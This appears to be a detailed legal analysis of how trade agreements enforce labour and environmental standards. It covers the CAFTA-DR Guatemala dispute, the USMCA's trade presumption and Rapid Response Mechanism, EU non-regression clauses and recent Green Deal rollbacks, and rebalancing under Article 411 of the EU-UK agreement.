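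Avandia satisfied the trade condition, but the United States still lost because Article 16.2.1(a) requires the same failures to form a course of inaction and affect trade. The panel had assumed that the eight failures together formed a course, but the evidence did not show that they affected trade as a group. Avandia's case by itself was a single failure, and the panel lacked evidence that the court's inaction there amounted to a sustained course. Proof of an advantage at several more workplaces might have been enough, though the panel did not say how many.

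The panel did describe another way a complaint could succeed. If failures to enforce the law are frequent and well known, other employers may conclude that they can break it too, and their combined savings may affect trade even if no single failure does. The United States had claimed that such effects spread through whole industries, but it offered no evidence that other employers knew about the cases. It had also based its claims on particular workplaces rather than on a general breakdown of enforcement, so the panel did not assess how Guatemala's labour courts worked overall.

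### Could the failure give an advantage, or did it?

A trade link of this kind can be read as a conditions-of-competition test, under which a complainant has to show that the failure could give a trading company an advantage. It can also be read as something like a trade remedy, such as a duty on subsidised imports, where a government has to show both the subsidy and the harm to its own industry. A complainant would then have to show how much the company saved and how the saving affected trade.

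A hypothetical clothing factory illustrates the difference between the two tests. It has costs of $10 million a year, including $3 million in wages. It dismisses nine organisers and never pays the $30,000 it owes them, which saves 0.3% of its annual costs. A union might have raised wages by 5%, so its absence could save another $150,000 a year. Under the first test, the complainant need only show that a factory free to dismiss organisers can expect to pay less than one that is not. Under the second, the complainant needs a figure like the $150,000, which depends on the wages a union would have won, and must then show what the factory did with the money.

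The panel used the language of the first test, but it looked for an advantage that an employer had actually gained. When the alleged saving was unpaid wages or cheaper loading, it wanted at least rough figures, much as in a trade remedy case. For Avandia, it accepted an inference from the circumstances. Ortino calls the result ambivalent and asks whether relaxing the standard of proof turns a test of actual effects into one of potential effects.

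Ortino agrees with the panel that competition matters more than trade flows, but would count potential advantages as well as actual ones. The ordinary meaning of "affecting" does not require an effect to have already occurred. World Trade Organization rulings on similar wording protect the opportunity to compete, whether or not trade has changed. The panel set those rulings aside because "affecting" there defines which measures a rule covers, whereas in CAFTA-DR it forms part of the duty itself. Ortino replies that rearranging the sentence could move the phrase from one role to the other without changing its meaning. Labour clauses in trade agreements have also grown stronger, so the panel should at least have asked whether the parties meant to make CAFTA-DR's condition harder to meet than the one in NAFTA's side agreement.

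These are good arguments against demanding proof of an actual advantage, but they are less convincing as an answer to the panel's worry about the broad test. Almost any unpunished breach of labour law by an exporter could help it compete, so a test of potential effects would exclude very little. Ortino would probably accept that, since CAFTA-DR also aims to enforce basic workers' rights, but governments that care only about fair competition might not. Even under a looser trade test, the US might still have lost, because the panel would then have had to decide whether there was a course of inaction.

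The AFL-CIO's trade specialist, Celeste Drake, took a harsher view. In People's World's *After nine years, arbitrators bounce AFL-CIO complaint on Guatemala labor conditions*, she said that the panel had found Guatemala in compliance and that "these labor provisions simply do not work". The panel had in fact found 74 unenforced cases but held that the United States had not proved a breach. The distinction made no practical difference to the workers, and Guatemala faced no penalty.

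### How the USMCA shifts the burden

The USMCA keeps the phrase "in a manner affecting trade or investment" but changes how a complainant satisfies it. Under a footnote to the labour chapter's enforcement article, which Ortino quotes, a course of inaction meets the requirement if it involves a person or industry that produces goods or services traded between the parties, competes at home with goods or services from another party, or has an investment in the country at fault. The footnote does not mention competitive advantage. Ortino notes that its definition is close to the "trade-related" reading that the Guatemala panel rejected.

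The next footnote requires a panel to presume that the failure affects trade or investment unless the defending government shows otherwise. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), some members of Congress had criticised the labour and dispute settlement chapters and negotiated changes, which the three countries adopted in an amending protocol. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the presumption as one of several changes intended to remove perceived hurdles to enforcement.

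Under these rules, most of the trade evidence in the Guatemala case would have been unnecessary. The three clothing manufacturers would have met the definition because they exported to the United States. Solesa probably would have too, because the definition covers an industry as well as a company, and the United States imported Guatemalan rubber every year. It is less clear whether the shipping companies would have met it, since loading a ship for a Guatemalan exporter may not be a service traded between the parties. But Guatemala would have had to prove that it was not, so the gaps in the evidence would have counted against Guatemala instead of the United States.

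A government can still rebut the presumption, though the definition leaves it little room. It would have to show that the employers concerned neither traded with another party nor competed with its products, and had no relevant investment, as might be true in a case about a town's street cleaners. Showing that an exporter gained nothing from the lack of enforcement would not be enough.

The other conditions remain, so a complainant must still prove a sustained or recurring course of inaction, which the Guatemala panel found to be a close question. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the USMCA keeps the standard US language on reasonable enforcement discretion and good-faith decisions about resources. A complainant with evidence about 74 workers, as in the Guatemala case, could therefore meet the trade condition but fail on one of the others.

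### The USMCA's non-derogation articles

Different articles apply when a government weakens its law rather than failing to enforce it. Article 23.4, on labour, forbids a party to waive or derogate from certain laws in a manner affecting trade or investment. It covers laws on basic rights, such as joining a union, but covers laws on pay, hours and safety only in special trade or customs areas such as export processing zones. Exempting one such zone from safety rules might therefore breach the article, but a nationwide exemption would not.

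A panel would have good reason to give "affecting trade or investment" the same meaning here as in the enforcement article. It is less clear whether the presumption would also help the complaining government, because it refers to "a failure", and a government accused of granting a waiver might argue that this means only a failure to enforce.

The environmental article, 24.4, has a different trade link, forbidding a party to weaken protection by waiving or derogating from its environmental laws "in order to encourage trade or investment". As in CETA, those words concern purpose, which a presumption about effects cannot establish. If Mexico relaxed a pollution limit and steel exports rose, the United States would still need evidence of why Mexico had relaxed it. The USMCA therefore makes the link to trade much easier to prove when a government stops enforcing its environmental law than when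 it openly weakens that law.

The agreement's ordinary dispute settlement procedure applies to both articles. The governments must first consult, and if that fails, the complainant can request a panel. Under Chapter 31 of the agreement, as published by Global Affairs Canada, the panel is established as soon as the complainant delivers its request. The Congressional Research Service explains that a party can no longer block a panel by refusing to help choose its members. If the complainant wins and the two sides cannot agree on a solution, the complainant may withdraw trade benefits, for example by raising tariffs. The agreement also encourages cooperation in environmental disputes, as the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* describes, but it has no separate panels for them.

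No government is known to have taken a case to a panel under either article. The threat of tariffs may have discouraged governments from weakening their laws, or nobody may have wanted to start such a dispute with a major trading partner, and we cannot tell which from the absence of cases.

### Cases against single workplaces

The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism is the part of the USMCA's labour rules that governments do use. It lets the United States complain that a particular workplace in Mexico has denied workers the right to organise or bargain collectively. According to Opportimes' *Industrial policy in the USMCA includes the MLRR*, the United States can have the facts checked quickly and, if necessary, impose sanctions. It had used the mechanism more than 30 times by early 2025. Trade Justice Network's *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections* (2026),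 a joint statement by unions and campaign groups, says the mechanism contributed to dozens of victories for workers who joined genuine unions and negotiated strong agreements.

The mechanism drops most of the requirements that the United States failed to meet in the Guatemala case. A complainant does not have to show a pattern of failures or estimate anyone's costs. If a Mexican exporter dismissed the whole committee of a new union, as Avandia did, that single event could support a case. Sanctions can also apply to the company's goods, so the employer that broke the rules bears much of the cost.

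The USMCA's Rapid Response Labour Mechanism compares an employer's conduct with the rights its workers already have. It is not a non-regression rule, because it does not compare an old law with a new one. *Mexico Prevails in First USMCA RRM Panel Decision* (2024) explains that the first panel to decide a case under the mechanism ruled that it did not cover the dispute, because Mexico's old labour boards were still handling it under the law that applied before the country's 2019 reform. If Mexico's parliament weakened the reformed law, the United States would have to use the labour chapter's other articles.

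### The 2026 review

The USMCA requires its members to review the agreement after six years. At the review on 1 July 2026, the United States declined to renew it in its current form, according to EIN Presswire's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The agreement, including its labour and environment chapters, stays in force. The three governments must now meet every year until they agree on an extension or the agreement expires in 2036, according to FreightWaves' *USMCA enters uncertain future after U.S. rejects automatic renewal* (2026).

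The labour debate around the review has mostly concerned the Rapid Response Mechanism. Opportimes reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress in December 2025 that the mechanism had brought progress, but that enforcement was still insufficient and uneven, and that this hurt American competitiveness. Mexico's car industry association wants Mexico to be able to bring cases against workplaces in the United States and Canada. The unions in the Trade Justice Network's September 2026 statement complain of flawed investigations and long delays, and want the mechanism to also cover discrimination, child labour, forced labour and unsafe work. None of these proposals would change the non-derogation articles.

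## What do the EU's free-trade agreements forbid, and does the EU comply?

The USMCA's non-derogation articles require an effect on trade in labour cases and a commercial purpose in environmental ones. The EU's 2011 agreement with South Korea requires both in either kind of case. It was the first of a new generation of EU agreements, which all set out the parties' labour and environmental commitments in a trade and sustainable development chapter. These chapters bind the EU as much as its partners. Akdogan (2026), in *When Internal Politics Meet External Duties*, compares the chapters' wording and argues that the EU is now breaching them by delaying and weakening its own environmental laws.

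### Two articles about domestic law

Two articles in these chapters deal with the level of protection in a party's own law. In the Korean agreement, the first is Article 13.3, on the right to regulate. It recognises that each side may set its own levels of labour and environmental protection and change its laws. But each must "seek to ensure" that its laws provide for high levels of protection, and "strive to continue to improve" them. These duties require only effort, so a government that tries and fails has not broken them.

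In the agreements with Singapore, Ukraine and Central America, among others, the parties promise unconditionally that they "shall continue to improve" their laws. More recent agreements, such as the one with New Zealand, again require only an effort towards high protection, but they use "strive" where the Korean text uses "seek". Akdogan reads "strive" as requiring serious effort, whereas almost any effort would satisfy "seek".

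Either version would be hard to enforce. Akdogan takes "high" to mean above the usual level, but points out that there is no agreed way to measure average environmental protection across nearly 200 countries. The treaties also don't specify how often a party must improve its laws, or whether it may ever stop.

The second article, 13.7, is on upholding levels of protection. Its first paragraph is an effective-enforcement clause, worded almost the same as the clause in the Guatemala case. Its second paragraph is the non-regression clause, which says that a party may not "weaken or reduce" the protection in its laws "to encourage trade or investment", by "waiving or otherwise derogating from" those laws or offering to do so, "in a manner affecting trade or investment between the Parties".

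The non-regression clause matters most where a country's rules are stricter than any treaty requires. Suppose Korea's limit on a pollutant is twice as strict as the international standard. If Korea relaxed it to that standard, it could argue under Article 13.3 that its laws as a whole provided high protection. Article 13.7 covers the relaxation itself, but only if it has the required link to trade.

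### Purpose, effect or both

The EU's agreements differ in how they word that link. Suppose country A exempts its steel mills, which export to country B, from a pollution limit. The exemption counts as a waiver under all three texts below, but whether it is forbidden depends on A's reasons and on what the mills gain.

| What A does | "In order to encourage trade or investment" (New Zealand) | "In a manner affecting trade or investment" (Singapore) | Both conditions (South Korea) |
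|---|---|---|---|
| Grants the exemption to increase exports, and the mills' costs fall | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Grants it to increase exports, but customers insist on clean steel, so the mills save nothing | Breach | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
| Grants it to save the cost of inspections, and the mills' costs fall | No breach | Breach | No breach |

The Korean wording is the hardest of the three to breach. The agreement with Vietnam is also demanding, because a breach must affect both trade and investment.

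No panel has yet interpreted "affecting trade" in an EU agreement. Akdogan expects a future panel to follow the one in the Guatemala case and require actual effects on trade, but thinks potential effects on investment should be enough. A change in the law can deter investors before they commit any money, and EU law on the free movement of capital already counts potential effects. This reading would help complainants, but it gives "affecting" two meanings within one phrase, and a trading partner has no obvious reason to accept an analogy with the EU's internal law.

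The EU's recent agreements mostly use the purpose test. Akdogan regrets this at one point, because intent is hard to prove, but elsewhere suggests that the EU wanted a standard that was easier to enforce. The difficulty of proving intent depends on how openly a government states its commercial motives, and one that keeps quiet about them may avoid a finding of breach. The commercial purpose does not have to be the only one, or to concern trade with the particular partner.

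Scholars disagree about whether a duty not to "waive or derogate" from a law also stops a party from changing it. Akdogan argues that these words apply when a government departs from a law that remains in force, not when parliament changes the law. On that reading, the agreements with Singapore, Vietnam, Central America and Canada, which prohibit only waiving and derogating, allow a party to repeal a law to attract investment. Mitchell and Munro read such clauses more broadly, and the joint instrument that the EU and Canada agreed in 2016 supports the broader reading of the Canada agreement. The New Zealand agreement avoids the problem by forbidding a party both to weaken the protection in its law and to waive or derogate from that law.

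### The case against South Korea

The only dispute that has reached a panel under one of these chapters concerned trade unions in South Korea. IISD's *The “trade-related” conundrum of the EU–Korea FTA Expert Panel* (2021) explains that Article 13.4.3 of the EU–Korea agreement commits both sides to respecting, promoting and realising fundamental labour rights, including freedom of association. They must do so in line with their obligations as members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. These rights come from a 1998 ILO declaration, which the labour chapters of US trade agreements also incorporate, as LeClercq notes in *The Panel Report Under the EU-Korea Trade Agreement Concerning Labor Practices* (2021).

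The EU asked for a panel in July 2019 and made two claims against Korea (Sabitha, 2024, *Adjudicating Sustainability Standards under FTAs*). The first was that Korea's union law did not count self-employed and dismissed people as workers, and so denied them the right to form or join a union. The second was that Korea had not kept its promise to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the ILO's fundamental conventions, four of which remained unratified.

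Korea replied that the panel had no jurisdiction. Article 13.2.1 limits the chapter to measures affecting "trade-related aspects of labour", except where the chapter provides otherwise, and the EU had not shown that the union law affected trade. The EU argued that Article 13.4.3 was one of the exceptions, and did not try to show an effect on trade.

In its January 2021 report, the panel agreed with the EU because a commitment to eliminate "all forms" of forced labour cannot mean only forced labour in trading industries, and because a country cannot ratify an ILO convention for just some of its workers. The panel also found that parts of Korea's union law breached the agreement. It rejected the EU's claim about ratification because the agreement required only efforts to ratify, and Korea had made slow but tangible efforts since 2017.

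Sabitha objects that the panel answered the wrong question. Nobody disputed that ILO rules cover all workers, Sabitha argues, but a trade agreement can adopt another treaty's rules only so far as they concern trade. Sabitha also warns that if no link to trade is required, the EU could use trade agreements to enforce ILO standards in general, which might make developing countries warier of signing such chapters. The objection is weaker against the panel's first reason than against its second, which concerns how the ILO works, because the words "all forms" are in the trade agreement itself and it would be strange to promise to end forced labour only where it affects exports.

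The ruling does not settle what the non-regression clause means. The EU complained that Korean law fell short of an international minimum, not that Korea had reduced its protection, so the panel did not need a baseline against which to measure a reduction. As Akdogan points out, the panel also recognised that Article 13.7 has its own express link to trade.

A future complainant might still quote the panel's remark that national measures implementing these labour rights are "inherently related to trade". Sabitha notes that the panel did not need this point to decide the case and did not base it on any analysis of the Korean measures. If the remark applied to Article 13.7, a complainant could establish the trade link for any cut in these rights without evidence, a result that the Guatemala panel refused to accept.

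According to *The EU-Korea Labour Dispute*, Korea ratified three ILO conventions and amended its union law as a result of the dispute, even though the panel could only make recommendations.

### From recommendations to possible sanctions

Under the Korean agreement, a government must first ask for consultations. After 90 days it can request a panel of three experts, which has another 90 days to report. The parties must then make "their best efforts to accommodate" the panel's advice, while a joint committee monitors what they do. In an ordinary trade dispute under the same agreement, however, the losing side has to comply and must announce within 30 days how long it needs. The complainant can ask the panel to check the result and, if the breach continues, can withdraw trade benefits.

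Except in its agreement with the United Kingdom, the EU kept its sustainable development chapters out of this ordinary procedure for more than a decade. Critics called the chapters toothless. In 2022, as Akdogan describes, the European Commission announced that it would extend the compliance stage of the ordinary procedure to these chapters, and accepted for the first time that the EU might use trade sanctions for certain grave breaches. The 2024 agreement with New Zealand was the first to bring the chapter into the ordinary procedure.

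The sanctions cover serious breaches of the Paris Agreement on climate change and of the fundamental ILO conventions. These are international commitments, whereas the non-regression clause mainly protects national rules that go beyond them. If New Zealand weakened a very strict environmental rule to an average one to attract investors, the EU could get a ruling and press for compliance, but it could not respond with tariffs unless the change was also one of those serious breaches.

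### Mercosur and other recent agreements

The EU signed an agreement with Mercosur, the South American bloc that includes Brazil and Argentina, in January 2026. Under Article 18.2, a party "should not weaken" the levels of protection in its environmental or labour laws "with the intention of encouraging trade or investment". Under the next paragraph, a party "shall not waive or derogate from" those laws in order to encourage trade or investment. The agreement therefore forbids exemptions for this purpose but only recommends against weakening the laws themselves. NAFTA's negotiators made the same change from "shall" to "should" in 1992. Akdogan notes that the Mercosur text omits the word "reduce" from the first of these paragraphs, but the use of "should" probably matters more, because a complainant would struggle to prove that a party had breached it.

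The agreement does have a strong remedy for one subject, climate change. According to a European Commission factsheet, the Paris Agreement is an "essential element" of the trade agreement. Either side may suspend the trade agreement if the other leaves the Paris Agreement, or if it considers that the other has seriously breached it. This remedy would not cover an ordinary cut in, say, water protection.

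Other recent texts are closer to New Zealand's. The EU's agreement in principle with Mexico and its proposals to India and Australia contain separate duties not to weaken the law and not to waive it, both worded with "shall". All three texts, and the EU's proposal to Indonesia, use the purpose test.

### Has the EU broken its own clauses?

Since 2024 the EU has postponed or relaxed many of the laws it adopted under the European Green Deal, its programme for climate and environmental policy. Many of the changes are part of the Omnibus package, which the Commission proposed in February 2025 to reduce the burden of regulation on companies. Akdogan argues that a trading partner could bring a case over them. These are some of the main examples:

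| Law | What changed | Had the EU already adopted the stricter rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Deforestation Regulation, on goods produced by clearing forests | The EU postponed it by a year, and in December 2025 by another year | Yes, but it did not yet apply |
| Sustainability reporting by companies | New thresholds of 1,000 employees and €450 million in revenue exclude about 90% of firms | Yes |
| Due diligence, which requires companies to deal with environmental and human rights harm in their supply chains | New thresholds of 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in revenue exclude most companies | Yes, but it did not yet apply |
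| Carbon border levy on imports | Importers of less than 50 tonnes a year, about 90% of the total, are exempt | Yes |
| Nature Restoration Regulation | The EU weakened the proposal before adopting it in 2024 | No |

Nature restoration is the weakest example. Akdogan acknowledges that a clause that protects "laws" does not cover changes to a proposal before its adoption. Akdogan suggests that some agreements also cover policies, so that retreating from an announced policy could be a breach. But even the diluted regulation gave nature more protection than it had before.

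It is harder to say whether the delays reduced protection. Suppose a law lowers a pollution limit from 10 units to 5 in 2026, and parliament postpones the change to 2028. Until then factories may emit 10 units, which is no more than they may emit today but twice what the law would have allowed without the postponement. A complainant would argue that the adopted law sets the baseline, and the EU would argue that a rule that has never applied has not yet protected anything. The phrase "protections afforded in its laws" in the Korean agreement could support either argument.

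Akdogan's main example of a change to the substance of the deforestation law was never adopted. The European Parliament voted in November 2024 for a "no-risk" category of countries that would have faced lighter checks, and Akdogan treats this as part of the law. But Parliament dropped it the following month in negotiations with the member states.

The carbon border levy is also a doubtful case. The exemption covers about 90% of importers, but the Commission says the levy still applies to 99% of the emissions in the goods concerned. If the levy exists to reduce emissions, the share of emissions covered is the better measure, and the loss of protection is small.

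The changes to the reporting and due diligence rules are more serious. The EU had adopted the reporting directive in 2022 and the due diligence directive in 2024. Akdogan at one point wrongly describes them as proposals that had not completed the legislative process, which would have been a good defence for the EU. The EU could still argue that a reporting rule only informs investors and does not itself protect the environment. That argument is less convincing for due diligence, which requires companies to act on the harm they find.

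Even if the EU lowered protection, it may not have done so in a way that every agreement forbids. Akdogan reads "waive or derogate" as covering only departures from a law that stays in force, but the EU changed the law itself. The Korean clause forbids weakening protection "by waiving or otherwise derogating", so on this reading it would not cover any of the changes, and neither would the clauses with Singapore and Canada. Akdogan's case under those three agreements therefore depends on the broader reading that Akdogan rejects. The New Zealand agreement avoids this problem because it forbids weakening the law itself.

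### Competitiveness as evidence

Much of the evidence of purpose comes from the Commission itself. In communications that Akdogan quotes, it says that lighter regulation will "boost competitiveness and unleash growth" and "unlock investments". A government could cite such a motive in its defence under the EU's labour directives, but the same statement helps to prove a breach of a clause that forbids lowering protections to encourage trade or investment.

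The EU's best reply is that competitiveness is different from trade or investment. A government may simplify its rules to remove duplicate paperwork or help small companies. Almost any economic reform makes a country a little more attractive to investors, and if that were enough to meet the purpose test, the test would exclude very little. This argument is reasonable for simplification in general, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to unlock investment.

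The purpose of the deforestation delay is less clear. When the Commission proposed the first delay, it said it was responding to calls from global partners for more time to prepare. That might count as encouraging trade, but the trade was largely other countries' exports to the EU. A clause meant to stop governments from undercutting their partners is a poor fit for such a case.

The evidence of an effect on trade is even weaker. Akdogan relies on complaints from Brazil and the United States that the deforestation law would harm their exports. Those complaints suggest that the law would affect trade, but the delay spared these exporters that harm. Neither country had a trade agreement with the EU in force at the time. Human Rights Watch objected that the delay punished companies that had prepared on time, which suggests an effect on competition. But the advantage went to unprepared companies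 wherever they were based, and a complainant such as Korea would need evidence about trade between itself and the EU. Akdogan does not estimate how much any European company saved in competition with a Korean one.

### The claims about enforcement and improvement

Akdogan also claims that the repeated delays amount to a sustained failure to enforce environmental law. This is hard to accept, because the authorities cannot enforce a duty before it applies. Akdogan concedes that the line between a law's timing and its enforcement is not always clear, but considers the claim reasonable to bring.

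The other claim concerns the duty to improve domestic law. Akdogan argues that the EU has breached this duty under every agreement with a sustainable development chapter. That is too broad, because Akdogan also says that the agreement with Vietnam contains no such duty. Akdogan also argues that a complainant would not need to prove a trade link. However, Article 13.2.1 of the Korean agreement might require one, because the 2021 panel exempted only the commitments in Article 13.4.3 from that requirement.

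The claim is strongest under the agreement with Singapore, where the parties "shall continue to improve" their laws. A postponement is plainly not an improvement. But the treaty sets no timetable and recognises each party's right to modify its laws. The EU could argue that it has to show progress across its environmental law over several years, not in every amendment, and cite the Nature Restoration Regulation as evidence of that progress.

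### Who would bring the case

The EU's broadest defence is that most of the laws it has relaxed did not exist when it signed the Korean agreement. Its environmental protection has probably risen since 2011. If each new law raises the baseline, the EU faces more legal risk for adopting an ambitious deforestation law and then delaying it than a partner that never had one. This could discourage governments from raising protection, as with the standstill clauses that Advocate General Tizzano discussed. But Article 13.7 gives no date for the baseline, and the "protections afforded in its laws" most naturally refers to its current laws.

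The strongest claim would probably be New Zealand's, over the due diligence rules. After adopting these rules, the EU weakened them through legislation and gave investment as a reason. New Zealand would not have to prove any effect on trade. It might still lose if a panel accepted that the EU only wanted to simplify its rules. Even if it won, it could not impose tariffs for this kind of breach.

New Zealand may also have little reason to sue. Lighter rules in Europe often help foreign exporters and companies that supply European firms, which is why Brazil and others asked the EU to delay the deforestation law. Only governments can bring these cases. When weakening a law helps businesses on both sides, people who want forests protected have to persuade a government to complain about a change that benefits its own exporters.

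## How does the EU–UK agreement deal with standards that drift apart?

The EU's agreements with Korea, New Zealand and most other partners target governments that lower their own standards. But a gap can also open when one side tightens its rules and the other doesn't. Companies under the tighter rules then bear higher costs than their competitors abroad, even though neither side has broken a commitment. The Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which the EU and the United Kingdom concluded in December 2020, covers both situations. It contains non-regression clauses, which either side can enforce with trade sanctions. It also lets either side take a proportionate "rebalancing measure", most likely a tariff, when diverging standards materially affect trade.

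### A large competitor next door

While the UK was in the EU, its companies had to follow the same rules on pollution and working time as their competitors in France or Germany. After Brexit the UK could change those rules, and under the new agreement most British goods would still enter the EU without tariffs. Collins (2021) explains in *Standing the Test of Time* that many people believed the UK was planning a lightly regulated economy, a "Singapore-upon-Thames", which could hurt European businesses and undermine the EU's social and environmental goals. The EU's leaders sought in their March 2018 guidelines to stop the UK from gaining an unfair advantage by undercutting levels of protection. Their negotiator, Michel Barnier, asked for "robust guarantees for a level playing field", and "level playing field" became the agreement's name for its rules against unfair competition through subsidies,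 tax or weaker standards.

A promise not to cut the standards of 2020 would have met only part of this concern, because the EU expected to keep tightening its own. If the UK left its rules unchanged, British companies would gain a cost advantage each time the EU adopted a stricter one. The EU could have prevented this by requiring the UK to copy new EU laws, an arrangement called dynamic alignment. But the British government wanted the freedom to set its own rules, which Collins describes as one of the main motives for the Brexit vote.

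The EU–UK agreement deals with diverging standards through a compromise called rebalancing. Harmonising standards is not the agreement's stated purpose, so each side may set its own. But if the resulting gap seriously affects trade or investment, either side may respond.

### A promise tied to the end of 2020

The non-regression clauses are Article 387(2), on labour and social standards, and Article 391(2), on the environment and climate. In the text published by the Council of the EU, a party may not "weaken or reduce, in a manner affecting trade or investment between the Parties", its levels of protection below those in place at the end of the transition period. That period, during which EU law still applied in the UK after Brexit, ended on 31 December 2020.

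This baseline is fixed, unlike the moving one in CETA, the EU's agreement with Canada. Suppose the UK's limit on a pollutant was 10 units in 2020 and the UK tightened it to 5 in 2024. It could return to 10 in 2027 without breaching Article 391, because protection would be no lower than in 2020. Likewise, the EU's retreat from laws it adopted after 2020, such as those on deforestation and due diligence, breaches the UK agreement only if protection has fallen below the 2020 level. A government can therefore try a stricter rule without legal risk under these clauses, but the clauses protect less of the law as standards rise.

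Under Article 391(4), a target that environmental law in 2020 had already set for a later year is part of the baseline, a point the Korean agreement leaves open. The UK therefore could not drop a 2030 air quality target on the grounds that it had not yet taken effect. For greenhouse gases, the baseline is the 40% cut by 2030 that the EU had as its target in 2020, and the UK's share of that target.

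Both articles refer to the protection the law gives "overall" in each of several areas, such as occupational health and safety or waste management. A government can therefore probably loosen one safety rule if it tightens another, although the agreement has no method for adding up their effects. The labour chapter does not cover social security or pensions.

For the EU, the clauses cover only protection that is common to all member states. If EU law guarantees four weeks of paid leave and France guarantees five, France can cut its fifth week without putting the EU in breach. The UK is held to the level of its own law, so cutting a British rule that went beyond EU law in 2020 could be a breach. The clauses therefore protect more of the UK's law than of France's or Germany's, even though they bind both sides in the same words.

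A complainant does not have to prove that the government intended to encourage trade. A failure to enforce the law can also be a breach, and it does not have to be a sustained or recurring course of inaction, one of the conditions the United States had trouble meeting in the Guatemala case. Ortino (2022), in *Protecting Workers' Rights using the EU UK TCA*, a study for Britain's Trades Union Congress, notes that even a single breach could be enough if the complainant proves an impact on trade or investment. Collins points out that the complainant has to prove an effect on trade because the agreement, unlike the USMCA, does not presume one.

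### From consultation to suspended obligations

A complaint under these clauses starts with consultations, which must begin within 30 days of the request. After 90 days the complainant can ask for a panel of three independent experts. The panel normally has 100 days to deliver an interim report and 175 days to deliver a final one, which the parties must publish. If the panel finds a breach, the losing side has up to 105 days to announce what it will do. The complainant can then ask the panel to check whether that is enough, which takes another 45 days.

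Under Article 409(9), the losing side does not need to follow the panel's recommendations. This resembles the Korean agreement, but Article 410 adds a sanction. The losing side may choose its own way of complying. If it does not comply, it may offer temporary compensation, or the complainant may suspend some of its own obligations, for instance by restoring a tariff on certain goods. The suspension may not exceed the harm the breach caused the complainant.

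The EU–UK agreement allows sanctions to enforce the promise not to lower domestic standards. The sanctions in the New Zealand agreement don't cover that promise. The EU–UK chapter on international labour and environmental agreements is enforced only through the panel procedure, without sanctions.

If every stage takes its normal maximum, the procedure lasts 415 days, plus the time needed to appoint the panel. A company that had lost orders to a competitor with lower standards would then wait more than a year for a remedy, and might never get one if the panel found the effect on trade unproved.

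### Article 411 and the gap between two standards

Article 411, on rebalancing, applies if there are "significant divergences" between the parties in labour and social, environmental or climate protection, or in their control of subsidies, even if neither has broken a commitment. It compares the two parties with each other, whereas a complaint under Article 391 compares a party's current law with its law in 2020. A divergence may arise because one side cut its standards or because the other raised them. The agreement does not specify how large it must be.

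The divergence must also be causing "material impacts on trade or investment". Collins considers this a high threshold that only the most egregious cases would meet. The argument rests partly on dictionary definitions of "material" and "impact", and partly on an analogy with the law of treaties, where a "material breach" is one so serious that the other party may end the treaty. The analogy is not very convincing, because Article 411 covers lawful conduct and allows only a limited response. The article's first paragraph is a better guide. It refers to divergences that change "the circumstances that have formed the basis" for the agreement, which still suggests a more serious effect than a non-regression complaint requires, though not necessarily a catastrophic one.

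It is also unclear whether the harm must already have happened. The words "are arising" suggest that it must have at least begun. However, the article requires a party to base its assessment on "reliable evidence and not merely on conjecture or remote possibility". World Trade Organization rules use similar wording for imports that threaten to injure an industry but have not yet done so. A tribunal might therefore accept a well-supported forecast, such as one based on a company's signed contract to move a factory. It would be less likely to accept an economist's general prediction that investment will gradually move across the Channel.

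To meet the requirement for reliable evidence and have its decision survive arbitration, a government would probably need detailed procedures and something close to a judicial hearing, according to *A Few Quick Thoughts on the "Rebalancing" Provisions* (2020), a blog post from the day after the agreement's text appeared. The post suggests that the agencies that already investigate dumped or subsidised imports could do this work.

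A government that meets these conditions may take only measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate", both in what they cover and in how long they last. It must give priority to those that least disturb the rest of the agreement. It must also follow a fast procedure:

1. It notifies the other side of the measure it plans, with all relevant information.
2. The two sides consult for up to 14 days.
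3. If they do not agree, the other side has five days to ask for an arbitration tribunal. If it does not ask, the measure can take effect.
4. If it does ask, the tribunal has 30 days from its establishment to rule on whether the measure is justified.
5. If the tribunal misses that deadline, the measure can take effect three days later. The other side may then take proportionate countermeasures until the tribunal rules.

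The government can adopt the measure as planned if the tribunal approves it, but otherwise has three days to announce how it will comply, for example by withdrawing or reducing the tariff. A side that let the five days pass can still start an urgent arbitration afterwards. Neither side can use WTO rules to block a rebalancing measure, though *A Few Quick Thoughts on the "Rebalancing" Provisions* raises the possibility that a third country could complain. A British tariff on goods from a German factory might, for example, hurt an American company that supplies its parts.

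Article 411 does not settle whether the side planning the tariff must prove that the tariff meets the conditions or the other side must prove that it does not. It also leaves open whether the tribunal would decide the facts for itself or only check whether the government assessed them properly. The answers could determine the outcome of a close case.

| | Non-regression (Articles 387 and 391) | Rebalancing (Article 411) |
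|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | One side weakens its protection | The two sides' standards differ significantly |
| Compared with | That side's own level at the end of 2020 | The other side's current level |
| Is a breach needed? | Yes | No |
| Effect on trade or investment | Must affect it | Must have a material impact, shown by reliable evidence |
| Normal time before a sanction or measure | Up to 415 days, plus time to appoint the panel | About 19 days without a tribunal; otherwise about 50, plus time to appoint the tribunal |
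| Limit on the response | No more than the harm caused by the breach | Strictly necessary and proportionate |

### A tariff on glass bottles

A hypothetical example shows how the conditions work together. British factories make a million tonnes of glass bottles a year and sell them for €500 a tonne. Running the filters on their furnaces costs €20 per tonne of glass. The UK relaxes its emission limit to three times the EU's, so the factories switch the filters off. Over the next year, British sales to the EU rise from 200,000 tonnes to 250,000, and two EU factories cut production.

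| What the EU would want to show | Its evidence | The UK's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| The standards diverge significantly | The UK allows three times as much pollution from furnaces | Other British rules on the same factories are stricter |
| The divergence gives British factories an advantage | Each tonne costs €20 less to make, 4% of the price | Half the output goes to customers who insist on filters, so the average saving is only €10 |
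| The impact on trade is material | Britain sold an extra 50,000 tonnes, and EU factories lost orders | The pound fell by 5% that year, which could have lowered the price by €25 a tonne |
| The measure is proportionate | A 4% tariff on British bottles offsets the saving | The tariff should be 2%, and should end if the UK restores the limit |

The third row is the most difficult. If the tribunal treated Article 411 like a traditional trade remedy, the EU would have to separate the filters' effect from the exchange rate's. If it asked only whether the rule change had altered the conditions of competition, a saving of 4% in a business where customers choose mainly on price might be enough. The second approach fits better with an agreement whose stated aim is to prevent unfair competitive advantages, though the requirement for a material impact makes the question close.

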